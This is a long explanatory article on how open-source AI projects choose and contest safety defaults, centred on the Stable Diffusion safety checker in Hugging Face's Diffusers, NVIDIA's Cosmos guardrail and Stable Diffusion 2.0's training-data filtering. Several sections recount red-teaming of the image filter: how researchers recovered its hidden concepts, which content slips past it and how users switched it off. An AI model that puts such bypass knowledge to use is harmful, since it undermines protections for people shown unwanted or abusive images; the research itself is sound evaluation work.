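# How open-source AI projects decide and dispute safety defaults

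## What a safety default is and who can set one

Open-source AI projects publish software for building and running artificial intelligence. Many also publish trained models, which anyone may download, run and change. The projects range from an image tool run by one volunteer to programming libraries that large companies build their products on. Many include features meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks sexual images, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a password on a server. Someone has to decide whether each feature is on when a new user starts the program, and users, researchers, companies and regulators dispute these decisions.

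A safety default is the state of a protective feature (on, off or absent) when a user installs and runs the software without changing anything. The term covers security protections such as authentication and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can read, change or contact. It also covers features that were never written. An image generator with no filter is as unfiltered by default as one that ships with its filter off, but its user has no filter to turn on.

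In *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, Ruohonen (2024) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Their principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless a specific condition permits it. Later writers widened the principle to say that risky functions should be off by default and protective ones on.

An old version of Microsoft Word shows why a feature that is on by default differs from one that is merely available. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an informal study that collected Word settings files from several hundred people and counted how many of the 150 or more settings each person had changed. Fewer than 5% had changed anything. Word could save documents automatically, but this was turned off by default, so roughly 95% of these people worked without it. In interviews, they said Microsoft must have had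 a reason for turning it off, but it didn't. A programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant off, and nobody ever supplied the intended values.

### How strongly defaults hold

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. Both groups could change the preset answer with one mouse click. A third group had to choose with no default. Under opt-in 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The opt-in wording therefore kept consent well below the level people chose without a default.

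Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that consent to organ donation averaged 98% in seven opt-out countries and about 15% in four opt-in countries, as Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. Defaults work the same way in ordinary software. Every click on "next" in a quick installation accepts one, as Columbia Business School notes in an article on Johnson's research.

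*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared an opt-out condition with an opt-in condition. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a significant positive effect, ten showing no significant effect, and two in which the default backfired.

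Part of the variation depends on why people keep a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations: endorsement (people read the default as advice from whoever set it), ease (keeping it takes less effort) and endowment (people treat the default as what they already have). Two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. Effects were larger in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment, but not in those rated higher for ease. The researchers warn that the ratings were rough and that few studies varied how hard it was to switch. In software, switching can take anything from a single click to retraining a model, so the null result for ease is weak guidance here. The Word users fit endorsement well, since they credited Microsoft with a judgement that nobody had made.

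The organ-donation research also shows the limits of a default's influence. Dallacker and colleagues followed donations from deceased people in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which had all switched from opt-in to opt-out, and found neither an immediate nor a gradual increase after the switch. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers switches between 2000 and 2023, reports only a small and statistically non-significant rise. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) is more favourable to opt-out policies but also treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Whether a registered donor's organs are transplanted also depends on families, surgeons and hospitals. Similarly, an image filter that is on by default will probably stay on in most installations, but that does not show how many abusive images it prevents. The people most determined to make such images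 are also the most likely to look for a way to turn the filter off.

These findings may not carry over to technical users, and many users of open-source AI are technical. Unlike most of Spool's sample, programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of Word's settings. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024), a small pilot study, found that experts mostly set their own parameters when they created a machine-learning model, while students tended to accept the library's defaults.

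Larger samples show that experts leave most settings unchanged. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues examined the settings of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and several hundred users of the server programs Apache and MySQL. The people who run such software are mostly system administrators. Depending on the system, only 6.1% to 16.7% of parameters had been set by a majority of users. Of 620 configuration problems that users reported, 17.5% to 53.3%, depending on the system, arose because someone had kept a default that did not suit their environment.

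Many users also keep default security settings. *Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (2025) cites a survey of 1,263 developers who use tools that scan code for security flaws; 54% used the default rules. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), an analysis of questions about securing systems on the Stack Exchange forums, found that people often considered default settings secure enough. Some of those defaults, including encryption options for web servers, fell short of best practice.

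Ruohonen's review includes a study in which owners of wireless networks frequently changed the default configuration, and it concludes that much of the literature's reasoning about why people keep insecure defaults is speculative. It also includes a clearer comparison, from a study whose participants were happy to use two-factor authentication when registration set it up for them but would not take the steps to add it later.

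Technical users probably change the settings that get in their way and leave the rest. This matters for safety because some safety features are far more noticeable than others. A user sees at once when a filter blanks out a harmless picture, but a missing password causes no inconvenience until a stranger connects.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, measured that second situation. They used an internet-wide search engine to find 320,102 publicly reachable services running 15 common tools for self-hosted AI, then sent requests without any login to samples of them. Of 384 servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, 309 (about 80%) answered. Of 381 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface often installed alongside Ollama, 2 answered. They attribute such gaps largely to what the frameworks permit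 by default. The results show that people with enough skill to run a model server often leave it open when the software does not restrict access by default. The scan covered only machines already reachable from the internet, so it cannot show what share of all Ollama users are exposed.

### Where a default can sit

François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model inside it. A protection can sit in any of several parts of a system, and how hard it is to change depends heavily on where it sits.

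| Place | Example of a protective default | Who can change it for everyone | What it costs one user to change | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers remove sexual images before training | The developer, by training again | Full retraining, or further training on the missing material | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
| Model weights | Training teaches the model to refuse some requests | The developer, in a new release | Further training, or downloading a copy that someone else has altered | GPT-4chan |
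| System prompt | Instructions placed before the user's text ask for safe answers | Whoever publishes the reference code or the application | Editing a few lines of text | Llama 2 |
| Output filter | A separate program inspects each result and blocks some | The library's or application's maintainers | Changing a setting or deleting a few lines of code | Hugging Face's Diffusers; face-swapping tools such as ReActor and DeepFaceLab |
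| Library setting | The library refuses to run code hidden in a model file | The library's maintainers | Changing one option in the user's own program | PyTorch |
| Network or sandbox setting | A server accepts connections only from its own machine, or an agent works in isolation | The software's maintainers | One setting if the protection exists; building it oneself if it does not | Ray; OpenClaw |

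A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but few people could have produced them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers train modern models on thousands of specialised processors over weeks or months. They add that developers make many safety decisions while selecting data and carrying out the first, most expensive round of training. Much of what affects a model's safety is therefore fixed before its release. Users can still change its behaviour through fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on chosen examples, which needs far less hardware.

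Almost any user can change the safety layers that take less effort to alter. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes a scale from fully closed to fully open systems and observes that downloadable models make it easier for users to weaken or disable controls such as content filters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a filter, watch for misuse and withdraw access, but it can do none of this for copies that people run themselves. François and colleagues add that most closed models come with some built-in filtering of inputs and outputs, while open models often have no filter by default, which leaves developers to find and add their own.

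Projects also inherit defaults from the software they build on, which is called upstream, and pass them to the software built on them, which is called downstream. For example, an application that uses an image library inherits the library's filter setting, but may reverse it before users see it. Ordinary users get the setting that the last project in the chain ships with, and that project's developers may never have discussed it.

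Changing one default can also make another riskier. Hou and colleagues found that, among servers running the image-generation program ComfyUI that disclosed their system details, 41% used a launch option to accept connections from any address and had no authentication. That option changes the network setting but does not add a password.

### Who has the authority

A maintainer is someone who can accept or reject changes to a project's official copy. In every open-source project, some maintainer makes the final decision on what that copy contains, including its defaults. Projects differ in how people become maintainers and in who can overrule them.

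In the simplest arrangement, a single maintainer, usually the program's author, decides everything and can change a default in minutes without having to explain it to anyone. But one person has limited capacity for safety work. Tan and colleagues argue that such work, including adversarial testing and monitoring, needs sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide. A missing filter in a one-person project may therefore reflect the maintainer's beliefs about what software should do, or just a lack of time.

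Companies host many of the most widely used AI libraries. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) examines three. Google released TensorFlow, a framework for building and training models, in 2015. Meta's research laboratory maintained PyTorch, a rival framework, from its release in 2016. Hugging Face develops Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting trained models. Outsiders can contribute to such projects, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken publicly about outside developers' improvements to PyTorch. But the host company employs the core staff and sets their priorities. Hugging Face also runs the Hub, a platform that stores and distributes other people's models, so it both sets defaults in its own libraries and decides what may stay on the platform.

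A foundation can manage a project independently of any one company. In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. Such a transfer typically gives the foundation control of the project's name and budget. The same people may continue to review the code, since the engineers who know it best often still work for the original company.

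Communities can also build their own authority. The classic study of this is O'Mahony and Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, which examines Debian, a volunteer-run operating system. It found that Debian's members created formal positions of authority and then limited them with democratic mechanisms. These mechanisms let members revise their idea of leadership over time, and they eventually settled on a broader one than they had originally designed. According to Machado's *Study on Debian Governance and Social Organization*, the research drew on 13 years of the project's history, its public archives, and interviews with participants and former leaders. *Transition of Governance in a Mature Open Software Source Community* (Sadowski, Sadowski-Rasters and Duysters, 2007) describes the resulting system, which includes a constitution and elected leaders. Debian's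 history shows that volunteers can build binding procedures, but it is poor evidence that they usually do, because Debian is a single, unusually deliberate community.

Projects with written rules can still choose defaults carelessly. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) traces 81 changed default values in open-source cloud software. Developers mostly changed defaults in response to problems users reported, without systematic assessment. For 10 of 32 numeric settings, they adjusted the old value to fix a failure in live use, often with little confidence in the new one. None of these were AI projects, but the habit is probably not limited to cloud software.

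The research consortium is a newer form, suited to models that volunteers can't afford to train alone. Solaiman describes BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that developed the language model BLOOM in the open. Its more than 30 working groups covered subjects from the dataset to the carbon footprint. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, applied a similar approach to models that write code. It set out its structure, data policy and licensing choices in a public governance document. It built its training dataset, The Stack, from public code whose licences allow wide reuse, and included that code by default. BigCode did not ask programmers for permission beforehand, but they could check whether the dataset contained their work and ask BigCode to remove it. This opt-out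 rule kept in the work of programmers who had never heard of the project, which an opt-in rule would have excluded. The permissive licences make that easier to defend, but the research on defaults suggests that silence is weak evidence of consent.

### Freedom 0

BigCode also attached a licence to its model that forbids a list of harmful uses, which conflicts with one of the oldest principles in the field. The Free Software Foundation defines free software by four freedoms, the first of which, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the most widely accepted definition of open source, similarly requires that a licence not exclude any field of activity. By these standards, a licence that bans deepfakes or weapons research is not an open-source licence, even if the ban is sensible. Tan and colleagues report that open-source advocates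 made a similar objection to the restrictive terms in Meta's licence for its LLaMA models.

The case for Freedom 0 rests partly on doubt about who should judge what is acceptable. Solaiman points out that views of acceptable content vary with religion, culture and personal belief, and that a technical filter may be unable to tell consensual sexual images from non-consensual ones. The opposing case is that a developer who can foresee serious harm bears some responsibility for it. Solaiman cites a survey of language technology researchers in which about half thought professionals should bear ethical responsibility for misuse of the systems they release.

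A project can fully honour Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and still ship with every protection switched on, because a default only determines how the program starts. If a filter is on by default but has a documented setting to turn it off (an opt-out switch), people can still use the program for any purpose. Even without a switch, the freedom to change the code lets a capable user remove the filter. A maintainer who refuses to include a filter therefore needs a further argument, for example that the filter works badly or that toolmakers should not express a view on how people use their tools.

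### How people contest a default

Someone who dislikes a default can try several routes, and they differ mainly in who makes the decision at the end.

- An issue is a public complaint or request on the project's own page. It costs almost nothing to write, and a maintainer can close it without acting.
- A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which people discuss in public before a maintainer accepts or closes it. A common objection is that the new default would be a breaking change, meaning an update that makes existing code stop working.
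- A fork is an independent copy that other people develop in their own direction. It needs nobody's permission, and it can add a protection as easily as remove one. It changes the default only for those who find it, and its developers must keep up with the original or fall behind.
- A complaint to a hosting platform, such as GitHub, Hugging Face or Civitai, asks the company that stores and distributes a project to remove or restrict it. The platform decides under its own terms of service. Removal does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.
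- A licence lets a project's owners forbid certain uses and, in principle, sue those who break the terms. Enforcement requires finding the user, which is difficult when anyone can download the software anonymously.
- A vulnerability report treats an unsafe default as a security flaw. It may lead to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Companies check their systems against that catalogue, so an entry creates pressure that an ordinary complaint does not. The software's maker can have the entry marked as disputed.
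- Press coverage works through reputation. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key reason for developers to adopt safety measures. It weighs more on a company with customers than on an anonymous volunteer.
- Law can override everyone else, within its territory. François and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, rules on child sexual abuse material and copyright law among the measures that can require controls on what goes into an AI system and what comes out. Other laws address non-consensual intimate imagery, sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Ruohonen notes that recent cybersecurity regulations make secure defaults compulsory, which turns a maintainer's design preference into a legal duty for the products they cover.

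## The Stable Diffusion image filter in Hugging Face's Diffusers library

Stable Diffusion is a model that turns a written description into a picture. The company Stability AI released it to the public in August 2022, and many people ran it through Diffusers, Hugging Face's library of code for image-generation models. The library's developers gave Stable Diffusion an output filter, called the safety checker, and turned it on by default. The filter replaces some finished pictures with a plain black image.

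### How the filter works

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors (long lists of numbers). OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The vector for the word "nude" is therefore fairly close to the vectors of pictures that show nudity, and a program can compare a picture with a word without further training.

The developers published the filter's code without documenting it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the code:

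1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the prompt.
2. CLIP converts the picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. The filter compares this vector with three stored vectors for "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. A close match makes the next step stricter.
4. The filter compares the picture's vector with 17 more stored vectors. Each stands for a sexual term and has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22.
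5. If the similarity to any one of the 17 exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

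Invented vectors of two numbers instead of 768 can show the arithmetic. Suppose the vector for "nude" is (1, 0). The filter's real threshold for that concept is 0.19. A picture with the vector (1, 5) has a similarity of 1 / √26, or about 0.196, so the user gets a black image. A picture with the vector (3, 16) has a similarity of 3 / √265, or about 0.184, so the user sees it. If the second picture also matches one of the child concepts, the filter lowers every threshold by 0.01. The threshold for "nude" becomes 0.18, so the user gets a black image instead.

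Choosing these thresholds involves a trade-off. According to a code comment reproduced in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022), raising one setting strengthens the filter but blocks more harmless images. The developers left that setting at zero.

### What it catches and what it misses

The developers stored the 17 concepts only as vectors and did not publish the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP, including common English words, swear words and names of body parts, and looking for vectors identical to the stored ones. They found exact matches for 15 of the concepts and close guesses for the other two. A list published by LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training data, later supplied the missing words.

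All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the filter does not check for violence or gore. When the researchers asked for violent pictures, including violence against children, it blocked none. It also did not block realistic pictures of real people in invented scenes, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its image generator, DALL·E.

Boykis quotes the model card, the documentation page in which Stable Diffusion's publishers describe the model. It lists misuses including gore, harmful stereotypes, impersonating people without their consent, and showing sexual content to people who have not agreed to see it. The default filter covered only the sexual content, so preventing the other misuses depended on the licence and the user's conscience.

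Even sexual pictures often passed the filter. CLIP produces a single vector for the whole picture, so a picture that shows nudity among many other things can score below every threshold. Rando and colleagues tried one prompt for such a picture, and about half of the results passed. Stöckl (2022) also concluded in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* that the filter did not reliably block sexual content.

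*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that the filter flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had judged unsafe. The project invited participants to hunt for failures, so its pictures are harder for the filter to classify than ordinary ones. They also include violence and hateful content, which the filter was never built to detect. The 40% therefore reflects both the filter's errors and its narrow scope, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users saw sexual pictures they did not want.

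### Harmless pictures that went black

To illustrate a blog post, Boykis asked Stable Diffusion for a picture involving dolphins and got a black image. It came with a warning that the filter might have detected inappropriate content and a suggestion to use a different prompt or try again. The warning did not identify which of the 17 concepts had matched.

Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the term "nsfw" (not safe for work), probably because of the captions it learned from. Some abstract images also matched both a child concept and a sexual one.

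Stöckl ran a larger test, using the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns as prompts and generating ten pictures for each. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Some of the nouns were sexual, so some of the blocking was correct, but the filter also blacked out pictures generated from the definition of "system clock".

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) gives a cleaner estimate of the false alarms. It tested three filters, including this one, on real photographs that contained nothing inappropriate. The Stable Diffusion filter wrongly flagged 131 of 11,685 photographs without people, or about 1.1%. At that rate, someone who makes 500 harmless pictures would lose five or six of them. The filter's error rate was substantially higher on one of two sets of photographs with people. All three filters wrongly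 flagged women more often than men, even when the women were playing sports or eating.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other classifiers to judge images because the filter had a high false positive rate. An article on the same project in CVPR Daily, a newsletter for a computer-vision conference, gave "Asian woman" as an example of a prompt that might unexpectedly produce a black image.

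Each time the filter blocks a harmless image, a legitimate user has a reason to disable it. If it blocks harmless pictures of women more often than other harmless pictures, users who generate pictures of women have more reason to disable it.

### Why the developers hid the concepts

Users whose images were blacked out by the filter could not look up what had triggered it. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the user natolambert proposed a short description of the filter for the model card, explaining that the developers had deliberately hidden the concepts it detects to make it harder to reverse-engineer. Patrick von Platen, one of the main developers of Diffusers, accepted the text. Another user then asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, so that people could tell whether it blocked too little or too much for their purposes.

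When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the developers, the developers gave a different reason, saying they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers considered this a fair point but thought the drawbacks outweighed it, since application developers cannot add the protections a filter lacks if they don't know what it covers.

Neither reason for the secrecy holds up well. It failed almost at once as a defence against reverse-engineering, because the search took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. A warning above the list of 17 words would have spared most readers who did not want to see them. The confusion lasted for years, and in 2024 Leu and colleagues still described the 17 concepts as unrevealed, although the list had been public since 2022.

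### Who chose the default

Stability AI announced a limited release of the model for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public on 22 August. Rando and colleagues found that von Platen added the filter to the original Stable Diffusion repository only three days before the public release. That left outsiders almost no time to test it.

The best account of who wanted this approach to filtering comes from a later GitHub discussion, which Lightrun copied under the title *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*. A Hugging Face employee with the username meg-huggingface recalled that the approach had come from discussions with Stability AI and "definitely wasn't one I had recommended". meg-huggingface also wanted Stability AI to agree to any replacement, because the two companies had worked out the existing approach together.

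A user objected that Stability AI had no obvious standing here, since it neither maintained the original code nor was listed as an author on the research paper. The objection is only partly right, because Stability AI announced and ran the public release and so had a clear interest in what the public received. Still, the objection shows how hard it was for users to see who was responsible. By this account, people at two companies settled the default in private talks, a Hugging Face engineer wrote it into the code, and at least one colleague disagreed. The account rests on one person's memory, as meg-huggingface acknowledged.

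Von Platen also wrote the filter's official opt-out switch, which he proposed in October 2022 as pull request 815, "Give more customizable options for safety checker". The copy of the changelog kept by Safety, a company that scans software packages for vulnerabilities, lists the change among about thirty entries near the end of the notes for that release. The release's headline feature was faster image generation on Google's specialised chips. The developers soon published a patch release that repaired the filter for those chips.

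That patch was version 0.5.1, and users learned of the new setting from posts such as one in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai. The writer called the setting simpler than earlier methods, which suggests that people had already been bypassing the filter. The writer also asked readers to use the setting only for experiments and research, not in production services, demonstrations or anything else open to the public, and added that public use might breach the licence.

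The filter stayed on by default, but users could now turn it off with a setting instead of having to edit code. The library did not enforce the warning, because it cannot detect whether a program runs on a student's laptop or behind a public website.

Diffusers let developers either accept black images or go without the filter's results entirely, and some wanted an option in between. The person who opened the GitHub discussion pointed out that Reddit covers adult pictures with a notice that users click through, which was difficult to do in Diffusers. A proposed setting would have reported a match and left the picture intact, with blacking out as the default. An application could then have blurred the picture or asked the user's age.

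The discussion had 30 comments, 12 of them from maintainers. meg-huggingface agreed that Hugging Face should build better tools of this kind, but wrote that its engineers had not had enough free time and that the company had not yet approved a job for the work. A lack of staff therefore partly explains the crude default, even at a well-funded company.

### The 2023 ethical guidelines

Hugging Face published its *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* on 2 March 2023, too late to affect either the original default or the opt-out switch. The guidelines' stated aim was to guide maintainers' technical decisions about community contributions and to show the values behind those decisions.

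The guidelines contain six commitments:

- transparency in handling pull requests and explaining choices to users
- consistency in the attention that users receive and in keeping the project stable
- simplicity
- accessibility for contributors without technical expertise
- reproducibility
- responsibility for anticipating and reducing the technology's risks

The version in the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*, lists some of those risks, including deepfakes, impersonation without consent and sexual content in inappropriate settings. Under the guidelines, the maintainers will apply the commitments mainly when a technical choice raises a sensitive ethical question.

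The maintainers wrote the guidelines as promises about their own conduct, so if the guidelines bind anyone, they bind the maintainers. But they don't specify who decides whether a maintainer has broken them, and they include no appeal process or penalty. They also don't settle whether a filter should be on. A maintainer could cite simplicity to remove a filter that often fails, or responsibility to keep it, and the guidelines don't rank one principle above the other.

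Diffusers' ethical guidelines have modest practical value. If a maintainer closes a pull request without comment, the user who submitted it can cite the guidelines' promise of transparency and ask for reasons, which would have helped in the dispute over the hidden concepts.

### Requests on individual model pages

Both the library's maintainers and the owner of a model's page on Hugging Face's Hub can control this default. The page holds the model's files, including a list of the components that Diffusers should load. For the first versions of Stable Diffusion, that list included the filter, so the page's owner doesn't need to ask the maintainers before changing the default for everyone who downloads the model.

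Some users tried to remove the filter from individual models. IlyaEfimov (2022), in *Delete safety_checker*, proposed deleting its files from Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted by other developers, and withdrew the request the same day, 25 November. Three weeks later, yoriy0 (2022), in *Delete safety_checker*, made the same proposal for the same model. Nobody merged it, and it later conflicted with changes to the files. Greattimeloser (2023), in *Delete safety_checker*, proposed the deletion for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 2 January 2023 and also closed the request that day.

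None of the three requests succeeded, but no owner publicly rejected one, and no requester publicly gave a reason. The requesters may have wanted to change the filter only for themselves, without realizing that the request would affect everyone. The opt-out switch had existed for over a month when the first of them filed, so none of them needed an owner's permission to run the model unfiltered.

Other users asked for the filter. In *Safety Checker*, yekta asked a model's author to restore the filter that an earlier version had included, so that the model would work with the usual Diffusers code. Restoring it was unlikely to cause trouble, yekta wrote, because people could still turn it off. The author invited a pull request, and yekta submitted one. The motive was compatibility more than safety. Once a library's usual code is written to use a filter, leaving it out makes a model slightly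 awkward to use, which gives model authors a reason to include it.

In another case, the owner of a public demo on Hugging Face accepted a contributor's proposal to add a safety checker. The contributor explained that the owner would also have to turn the checker on with a separate setting, so accepting the code did not by itself change what visitors to the demo received.

The changes that affected most people came from the models' publishers and drew little dispute. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and did not list the filter among the model's components. Diffusers displayed a warning whenever a model loaded without the filter. On 24 November 2022, patrickvonplaten (2022) changed two lines on the model's page so that the warning no longer appeared, and merged the change himself, in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*. He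 gave no reason. A sensible reason would be that users who had not switched the filter off did not need a warning about it, but the change also left them without notice that the filter was gone.

Some users still noticed that the filter was missing from later models. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline*, samulik asked how to restore it and learned that each user now had to add it by hand, instead of having it on by default. A reply in Hugging Face's *SDXL Safety Checker* confirmed that the code for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a later model from Stability AI, did not include the filter either.

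### The missing watermark

A protection can also disappear when a library reimplements somebody else's model. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark to each picture that software could detect. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Any reason invisible watermarking isn't included and on by default*, ari-holtzman asked why Diffusers did not do the same. The user was concerned that generated pictures would end up in training data for future models, and a watermark would help developers filter them out.

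The person who replied on the forum was not sure whether the team had ever discussed watermarking, promised to ask, and suggested opening an issue on GitHub. It seems likely that nobody had decided against it. The developers had carried over the original code for generating and filtering pictures, but not the code for watermarking them.

Unlike the filter, the watermark would have had no drawback that ordinary users could see. It mostly benefits other people, such as those who assemble training data, so few users had a reason to ask for it. The filter attracted a 30-comment discussion because its errors annoyed the people who ran it.

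### NVIDIA's Cosmos guardrail

Cosmos is a family of open-weight models from the chipmaker NVIDIA that generate video for training robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Diffusers includes several of them, with a far stricter safety setup than Stable Diffusion's. Hugging Face's April 2026 documentation page *Cosmos* lists a dedicated safety checker as a component of the code for running the models.

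According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*, the guardrail first checks the prompt against a list of harmful keywords, then passes it to a language model that blocks harmful requests. After generation, a classifier inspects the video's frames. NVIDIA's documentation describes the first-generation Cosmos guardrail as built into the models' code, with no way to disable it.

That can only be true of the code as supplied, since anyone may edit a copy. Under the licence terms that NVIDIA (2025) published in April of that year, anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail in the model automatically lost the right to use the model. Under the current, looser terms, users lose their rights only if they remove a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A company may therefore replace NVIDIA's filter with its own, but may not run the model without one.

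NVIDIA's documentation for Cosmos Transfer 2.5 still gives the older rule in its summary of the terms, with no exception for a substitute. Users would have to read the licence itself to find out that replacement is allowed.

Stable Diffusion's licence restricts how people use the model, and NVIDIA's licence for Cosmos also restricts what they can do to its guardrails. This difference matters most to businesses, because a company that sells a product built on Cosmos risks losing its right to the model if it drops the guardrail, and NVIDIA can find that company. An anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to face enforcement. The clause also means that Cosmos doesn't meet the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software, because users are not free to change the program as they wish.

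### The default in 2026

Diffusers has reached version 0.43.0, according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Its filter default depends on the model and on which components the model's publisher listed.

| Model | What a user gets without changing anything |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | The safety checker, on, with an opt-out switch |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 | No output filter |
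| Stable Diffusion XL | No output filter |
| NVIDIA Cosmos Predict 2.5 and Transfer 2.5 | NVIDIA's guardrail, on, with licence terms against removing it |

Someone who moves from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion XL therefore loses the filter without touching a setting.

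## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the removal of sexual images from training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with an output filter that anyone can turn off. For version 2.0, released in late November 2022, Stability AI instead removed sexual images from the training data. The model therefore learned little about such images, and users can't reverse that by changing a setting. A dispute a month earlier over who could publish version 1.5 helps explain the change.

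### Who could release version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway, a company that makes creative AI tools, put Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face's Hub. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability AI had called the release "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had. It flagged the model as disputed, left it online while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to reply in public.

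Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that version 1.5 continued research by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich, and that the model had an open licence. He also thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", implying that the company was a sponsor with no claim to own the model.

Stability AI had already named Esser and Rombach as the project's leaders in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published that August. A commenter in the thread also argued that the licence on the earlier versions gives everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to distribute models derived from them, and that version 1.5 came from further training of version 1.2.

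Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request. Runway may have broken a private promise to wait, as some commenters suspected, but neither company produced such an agreement in the thread. On the public evidence, Runway had the right to release the model.

Stability AI did not explain in the thread why it had held version 1.5 back. After reading an article about the company's position, commenters concluded that it had wanted to make sexual deepfakes and similar images harder to produce before releasing it. Some blamed political pressure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, had asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office on 22 September to restrict access to open-source image models. The commenters' explanation is second-hand, but it fits the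 reasons Stability AI gave for version 2.0 a month later.

Commenters in the thread also made arguments that would return in the dispute over version 2.0. One preferred to filter finished pictures, because individuals could remove the filter while public websites could enforce it. The same commenter warned that filtering the training data would probably also spoil harmless pictures that depend on similar information. Another asked how an art student could learn to draw clothed people without knowing what a body looks like. A third predicted that fewer people would upgrade to a restricted version.

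### How the training filter worked

The developers trained version 2.0 on part of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the web. LAION, which assembled the collection, also supplied a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe and, like the output filter, relies on CLIP. The developers removed any image that scored above a cut-off, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives as 0.1 and describes as conservative.

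With a cut-off that low, most of the borderline images the filter removes should be harmless. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a discarded image that scored 0.11 had an 89% chance of being safe.

The developers raised the cut-off to 0.98 for version 2.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The scores below are invented to show the effect of this change.

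| Classifier's score for an image | Version 2.0 (cut-off 0.1) | Version 2.1 (cut-off 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.30 | Dropped | Kept |
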